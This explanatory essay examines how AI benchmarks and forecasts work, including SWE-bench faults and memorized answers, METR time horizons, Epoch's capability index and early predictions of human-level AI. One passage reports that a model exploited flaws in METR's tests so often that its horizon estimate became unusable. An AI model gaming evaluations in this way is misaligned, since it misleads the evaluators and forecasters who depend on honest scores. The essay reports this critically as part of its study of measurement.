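In their defence, several people had raised the objection before any machine succeeded. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow task without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance. He and his co-authors also admit their expectations were wrong.

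But if critics can always decide afterwards that a test was too easy, no result will change their minds. Kocijan and colleagues suggest harder tests, such as carrying out a new task from verbal instructions, but they don't say what score would satisfy them. Their examples of what AI couldn't do are also from 2022 or earlier, and models now do much work from written instructions.

We should score a forecast by whether the event happened and treat what the event means as a separate question. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 gave an 80% chance that a program would score 90% on the standard schemas by 2020. That happened, and later doubts about whether the program had common sense can't change her Brier score. Those doubts should affect what we infer from the event, such as how soon AI will manage other tasks that take common sense.

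The same rule applies to loosening the conditions. Nuance's prize required a score of at least 90% on hidden schemas and within five percentage points of people's score. The 89% score in June 2019 narrowly missed the first condition. It also missed the second, because people scored 96% on that collection. If someone forecast that a system would satisfy the prize rules in 2019, the 90.1% score on public sentences shouldn't make that forecast count as correct.

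### What SWE-bench Verified tests

Repairing software from a written report is one of the larger, open-ended tasks that might replace short multiple-choice questions. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes such repairs from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a user's description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is fixed and that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if its change passes all of them.

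Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable measure of how well AI solves real software problems.

The best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in early 2025. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, up only six percentage points in six months. OpenAI then announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores, and advised other developers to do the same.

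### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function named `get_annotation`, although that name wasn't in the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The other seven had various faults.

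The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, so a model that solved every fair task would score about 84%. The tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may have faults too. The research group Epoch AI gave a lower estimate, that 5–10% of tasks were flawed. On OpenAI's figures, a record of 80.9% was already close to the maximum, so the slow progress of the previous six months could have been due to the test and not to the models.

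A model can get past such a ceiling if it has memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, though the task description didn't, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the record had risen in six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so we can't attribute the whole rise to memorization.

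OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce parts of some descriptions or fixes word for word. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks this affected, so we can't correct any model's score for contamination.

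OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit then found faults in 200 tasks by one method and 249 by another, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

We also shouldn't treat a ceiling as exact. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but even by the lower count of faulty tasks, only 531 had no faults, so the best model must have passed at least 56 faulty ones. By the same count, only about 30 tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. For the other faulty tasks it passed, the model must have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

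### What the maintainers would accept

A project might also reject code that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

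The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them this time. METR divided the AI results by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with the automated tests. Without the correction, the gap would have been 35 points, part of it due to the maintainers' own inconsistency rather than the quality of the AI changes.

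Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human programmers usually get. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the figure of one half may well be out of date.

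A forecaster would most like to know whether the gap is growing. We can subtract a constant gap, but a widening one would make forecasts extrapolated from benchmark scores increasingly overoptimistic. METR found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that had held the record, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. This is very weak evidence that the gap is widening.

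### One test under different conditions

A score also depends on elicitation. In 2018, systems based on Google's language model BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer on a version of the Winograd test that asked whether one sentence followed from another. A year later, Kocijan got BERT to score 74.7% on the same items after turning them back into pronoun questions and training the model further. Someone who saw only the two scores might think a much better model had come out.

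The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task each time it tries. With 64 independent attempts, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96). The extra attempts only help if there is a way to pick out a correct solution, but a developer with a large budget and a good way to check answers can report a much higher score for the same model.

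One response is to test every model in the same way, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This makes the comparison fairer, but a standard set-up may suit some models badly and underestimate what they can do.

### How common are these weaknesses?

The largest recent review suggests that they are widespread. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The experts assessed how well the papers justified their claims about what the benchmarks measured.

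| Feature of the benchmark or paper | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that the test measures this ability | 53.4% |
| Compares the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of abilities whose meaning people dispute, such as "harmlessness". Almost every paper had at least one weakness. Bean and colleagues still call GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, generally valid despite likely contamination. Their figures are somewhat uncertain because most papers had only one expert reviewer, and when two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review.

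### What the remedies cost

The surest protection against contamination is to write new questions and keep them private. This is slow but practical for Winograd schemas. Davis could write about three an hour, and he has kept 60 unpublished since 2015. Realistic software tasks cost far more because experts have to write them and often grade the answers too. Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes, as they can with public tasks.

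Altering old questions takes less work. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a test of six models on reworded questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Scores fell most in law and ethics, two of the subjects whose questions were easiest to find online. That fits contamination, although computer science questions were also easy to find and scores there fell less.

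Rewording can make a question harder, so someone has to check each new version. Gevers and colleagues had five language models suggest new versions of 1,267 WinoGrande sentences and had to correct 433 by hand. They also threw out 82 because the original sentences were faulty. If the altered questions are published, they will eventually end up in training data too.

Using several tests of the same ability reduces the influence of any one test's quirks. If a model improves on automated software tests, on private tasks and in the judgment of maintainers, it has probably become better at programming. Using several tests takes more money and more human reviewers, and it helps only if the tests have different weaknesses. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both came from past changes to existing software, and the two benchmarks had many of the same faults, so a high score on both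 is not much more informative than a high score on one.

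## Epoch's capabilities index and METR's time horizon: one scale for old and new systems

No single benchmark can measure progress from the first large language models to those of 2026. GPT-2, from 2019, got most of the standard Winograd sentences right but would almost certainly fail every task in SWE-bench Verified. A 2026 model would score close to the ceiling on both, so neither test can measure how far apart the two models are. Forecasters have the same problem with future systems. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, nobody can predict the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2035, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough for them.

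Epoch AI and METR have each built a scale that covers the whole period. Epoch links many benchmarks, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people.

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It relies on item response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI gives each model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

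score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where exp(x) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a = 1 and D = 2, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability C | Expected score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | |
| 0 | 12% | 10 points |
| 2 | 50% | 38 points |
| 4 | 88% | 38 points |
| 6 | 98% | 10 points |
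| 8 | 99.8% | 2 points |

Capability rises by 2 in every row, but the score rises by between 2 and 38 points. Suppose each row is a year. A forecaster who extends the line from scores of 2% and 12% will predict 22% for the third year, but the true score is 50%. After scores of 12%, 50% and 88%, the same method predicts 126%. A forecaster who extends the trend in C gets every year right. Even a perfect benchmark will therefore seem to show progress slowing as scores approach 100%.

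With a larger slope, the same rise in score takes a smaller gain in capability. With a = 2, a model needs to gain only 2 units to go from 12% to 88%, so Epoch AI expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark whose questions are similarly hard is sensitive to small improvements, but only near that difficulty. Mixing easy and hard questions covers a wider range, but the results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level.

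Models that have taken more than one benchmark connect the old tests to the new ones. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that:

- an old model scores 50% on an easy test
- a later model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on a hard one
- a new model scores 88% on the hard test.

The old model's capability equals the easy test's difficulty. The later model is 2 units above the easy test and 2 below the hard one, so the hard test is 4 units harder. The new model is 2 units above the hard test. This puts it 6 units above the old model, although the two have no test in common. Epoch's method does this for all models and benchmarks at once and also estimates the slopes.

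In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch's researchers found that capability on this scale had grown roughly in a straight line over time. They hadn't given the method any information about dates or computing power, so it had no built-in reason to produce a straight line. This makes the line a useful baseline forecast. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above the trend that earlier reasoning models had set. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.)

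An index of 174 has meaning only relative to other values on the scale. Predicted scores depend only on C − D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave them all the same. For the same reason, a model with an index of 174 isn't "16% more capable" than one with 150. Epoch AI compares capability to a chess player's Elo rating, which also comes from results and not from any physical quantity.

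The index also depends on which models took which tests. If the later model in the example had seen some of the hard test's answers in training and scored 50% on it, we would conclude that the hard test was only 2 units harder than the easy one. The new model would then appear to be 4 units above the old one instead of 6, understating the progress by a third. In the real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so unrelated errors partly cancel out, but contamination that raises many models' scores on the same benchmark does not.

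The links tend to be weaker for smaller models, which have spottier coverage because Epoch tends to test the leading models first, as its staff say in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch has since changed the statistics behind the index to get better-justified estimates of its uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. This helps users see how much to trust a score, but it doesn't fill the gaps in test coverage.

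### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure using 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports typically about four attempts per task. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks in the later, larger set, so it used an expert's estimate.

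Each model then attempts the same tasks several times, a program scores the results, and METR fits a curve to them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same formula as Epoch's, with log₂ t as the difficulty and log₂ h as the capability. But METR gets the difficulty by timing people, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores. That gives METR's scale a meaningful unit, because a gain of 1 in log₂ h means the time horizon has doubled.

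For a model with a time horizon of 256 minutes and b = 0.5, the formula predicts 88% success on 16-minute tasks, 50% on 256-minute tasks and 12% on 68-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is only about 37 minutes, so a time horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the model can reliably complete four-hour tasks.

Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and the model always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

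### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 new short tasks and then tested models going back to GPT-2. Without the new tasks, the oldest models would have succeeded at almost nothing. A review of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives time horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, the last two both from 2025. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon grew about 3,300-fold in about six years, which is between eleven and twelve doublings.

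Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through the leading models and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. (Some news reports from November 2026 give four months for the original chart, a figure close to a later estimate for recent models only.) The early points are reconstructions, since nobody measured time horizons in 2019.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals for the 50% horizon:

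| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
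| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. This can happen because METR fits a separate slope b for each model. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models predicted unseen results better on eleven of twelve measures. With a single slope, models always rank in the same order on both horizons, so the reversal may well be noise.

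On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about a human work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From two seconds to 40 hours is a 72,000-fold increase, or about sixteen doublings.

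### How a new set of tasks changed the past

METR had already replaced its original task set in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, though it thinks this had a relatively small effect.

| | First version | Version 1.1 |
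|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of the original GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time, whole period | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
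| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The models hadn't changed, but on the second version the old ones had shorter time horizons and the new ones had longer ones, so progress between them looked faster. Between the original GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released about 32 months apart, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on the first version (once every 5.6 months) and 6.5 times on the second (once every 5.0 months).

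METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It prefers the new set, but had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. The unchanged figure of 196 days for the whole period is only limited reassurance, because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of testing those models again. We don't know how the new tasks would have changed their horizons.

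A later correction had a similar effect. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026 and lowered the estimate to 12.0 hours. Metavert puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days on the corrected data.

Time horizon forecasts should therefore name the version in their resolution criteria. Suppose someone predicted in early 2025 that a model released by the end of August would have a horizon of at least three hours. GPT-5 came out in August. The prediction would have failed on the first version, where no model had reached 2.5 hours, but come true on version 1.1.

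### Has progress sped up?

Kwa and colleagues thought the trend might have accelerated in 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt called this somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6 times a year, while one that doubles every 129 days grows about 7 times. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 would mean growth of 10 times a year. *METR time horizons*, written soon after the release of version 1.1, also estimated about 10 times a year, compared with 3 times before 2024.

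The case for a speed-up depends partly on the choice of tasks. On the first version of the task set, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196 days. On version 1.1, it is 107 to 161 days, entirely below that figure. But METR never ran the pre-2023 models on the new tasks, so this comparison uses results from two different scales.

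Nguyen and Fithian raise another possibility, that some of the fast growth in time horizons between 2023 and early 2025 may come from the scale rather than from faster improvement in the models. They estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty mostly rises with human time, but it is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 was at the lower end of the flat range in 2023, and the leading models had left it by early 2025.

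This can't explain the growth since then. On version 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about every 3.7 months, entirely above the flat range. Two models with wide error bars are weak evidence, but the November update suggests that a similar pace has continued for another year. The faster growth in time horizons since about 2024 is probably real, though the size of the change is less certain than the doubling times make it seem.

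A separate claim is that progress sped up again after October 2025 because AI had begun to do much of the work of developing AI. METR studied this at Anthropic with access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks this meets Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but didn't take part in the study.

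Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

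METR's time horizons don't yet show a second speed-up that large. At twice the earlier pace, they would double about every two months, but the reported doubling time is 3.6 months. This estimate could miss a recent speed-up, because a line fitted through several years of models responds slowly to recent changes, and public models may be less capable than unreleased ones.

### How far to trust the horizons

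METR has few long tasks, so the horizons of the best models are the least certain. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ. Their width is a good reason not to read much into the gap between two neighbouring models, but it matters less for a trend over several years and many doublings.

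The November update has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for them are estimates. If the human times for all tasks are twice their true values, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time stays the same. If only the estimates for long tasks are twice their true values, the newest models' horizons are overstated by one doubling, and progress looks faster than it was.

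In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain times. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

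Cheating has also made some results almost unusable. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests so often that its estimated horizon ranged from about 11 hours if METR counted these runs as failures, to 71 hours if it left them out, to more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

Even an exact time horizon would apply only to tidy tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a program could score every task in the original set, and that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, works best on such tasks. The tasks also come with full instructions and require no knowledge of earlier conversations or of how an unfamiliar office works. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and, as with SWE-bench Verified, when people judged the results.

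The difference seems large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of 80% horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use their own companies' models. The estimates were 33 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. In Faisal's account, the real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which would put the benchmark-based estimates at roughly nine and six hours.

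Naam didn't have METR horizons for these models, so he used estimates that convert scores on Epoch's index into horizons, which adds another source of error. The human times may also not be comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows it could finish the same work much faster. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 33. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing, which would matter more to forecasters than its size. If he is right, a forecast that extends METR's trend will overstate progress on real work even if it predicts the benchmark perfectly.

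The leading models on Epoch's index have the same weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on the index, on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment and that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. But Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models are improving at this kind of work too, but METR has too few such tasks to say how fast.

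## Early predictions of human-level AI and how they fared

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) found plenty of hype about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973 but little in the next two decades. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and looked up the original sources of many well-known predictions. Some of the most famous examples of hype looked weaker in context. He was testing the view that AI has always been overpromised, which would be a reason for forecasters to push today's predicted dates back. People who doubt that human-level AI is close often make this argument, pointing out that researchers have promised it since the 1950s.

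### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, made some of the best-known early predictions. Simon presented them on 14 November 1957 at a banquet for operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve how organisations run. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the talk. They expected four things within ten years:

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
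|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | Thirty years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | Between about 29 and 59 years late, depending on what counts as important |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Too vague to judge |
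| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | Missed on a plain reading |

The chess prediction is the easiest to score. Simon expected a computer to become world champion within ten years, but it took forty for one to beat the champion. That is a pace multiplier of 0.25, compared with about 0.67 for Turing's forecast. Read literally, though, the prediction may not have failed, because it made an exception if the rules barred computers from competing. Only people can compete for the title, which Kasparov kept after losing to Deep Blue.

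Chess also turned out to matter less than expected. Many early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence, according to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes. Deep Blue could only play chess, so someone who correctly predicted the year of its victory could still have been badly wrong about what would follow.

One candidate for the theorem is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that was about sixty years old when a program called EQP proved it in 1996. But people had posed the problem, and its importance is debatable. By autumn 2026, AI models had proved several famous conjectures, which should satisfy even a strict judge.

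Simon didn't say how many critics had to like a computer's music for his prediction to come true. If one favorable critic was enough, it had nearly come true before he made it. He told his audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing and that a competent judge found the results "aesthetically interesting".

Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording of the psychology prediction, but the version in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) stops at "qualitative statements". Almost any theory in psychology would fit the shortened version.

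Not everybody believed Simon at the time. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), the mathematician Richard Bellman gave would-be prophets sarcastic advice, which he called the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." In their *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell wrote that Bellman considered their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

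Simon never recanted his four predictions. In an email exchange a year after Deep Blue's victory (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. His assessment is fair only if the ten-year deadline doesn't matter.

### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's eight

Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually date this claim to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

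This defence is only partial, because Simon's forecast about jobs is compatible with a literal reading of "any work". Even if machines did every job better than people, comparative advantage means that it could still make economic sense to leave people the jobs in which the machines' lead was smallest. The context shows that Simon didn't expect mass idleness, but his claim about what machines would be able to do had still not come true by 1980 or 1985.

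The most extreme quotation comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, which has the AI researcher Marvin Minsky predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying this and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach, who called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months by itself, when it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

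Critics of AI hype can cite Minsky's 1967 prediction that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was wrong. His 1961 remark that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime was much more cautious, but machines had not done so when he died in 2016.

The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving a range. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989, provided that anyone built one in the next century. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine-led science around 1978, and in 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed any person in 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 he moved his central date from about 1979 to 1994 as he learned that progress was slow,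 but the later date was still too early.

### What more cautious people expected

Other scientists heard the same arguments and weren't convinced. At a 1961 panel discussion, the AI pioneer John McCarthy told John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM computer could eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

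Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer that spread each function over many components. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which Muehlhauser found largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for digital computers, which today's AI systems run on, when his arguments applied only to the programming methods of the time.

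McCarthy became more cautious. By April 1972 he thought nobody knew how long human-level AI would take, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing. In 1977 he estimated it would take "five to 500 years".

A few quotations can't tell us what most researchers thought. The best evidence is a poll from 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI, which Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported. The question was when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

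| Answer | Share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | Wrong by 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | Wrong by 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | Right |

The largest group made the most pessimistic prediction and was right, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field overpromised.

Little is known about the poll's method, according to *Michie Survey*, by the research project AI Impacts, and it's unclear whether Michie ran it himself. Respondents seem to have had only five possible answers, according to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, so those who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have chosen 50. Nobody asked respondents how confident they were. The poll also came late in the period of greatest hype, when many researchers had already seen their methods fail on harder problems, so it can't show what the field had believed in 1960.

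Muehlhauser asked himself what he would have believed in the 1960s. He thinks he might well have believed the optimists if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge.

### The hype of the 1980s

AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s because of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. One of them, R1, configured orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

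Muehlhauser concludes, from mixed evidence, that investors were excited about useful products rather than human-level AI. In a collection of 65 published forecasts, he found only three from 1971 to 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power. Senior researchers worried openly about exaggeration, and at a panel in 1984, near the peak of the boom, they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues about what might follow.

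The history therefore contains one clear wave of inflated hopes for human-level AI and another for business software. Two waves are a weak basis for a general rule about AI forecasts, and Muehlhauser warned against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the published ones.

### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had two researchers search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these 95 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

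Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. He used dates for partial AI or superintelligence unchanged. Some predictions required judgment, such as "within thirty years", which could be read as a range with a midpoint of 15 years or as an end date 30 years away.

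Predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictors most often placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that both groups might be guessing in the same way. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, but found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

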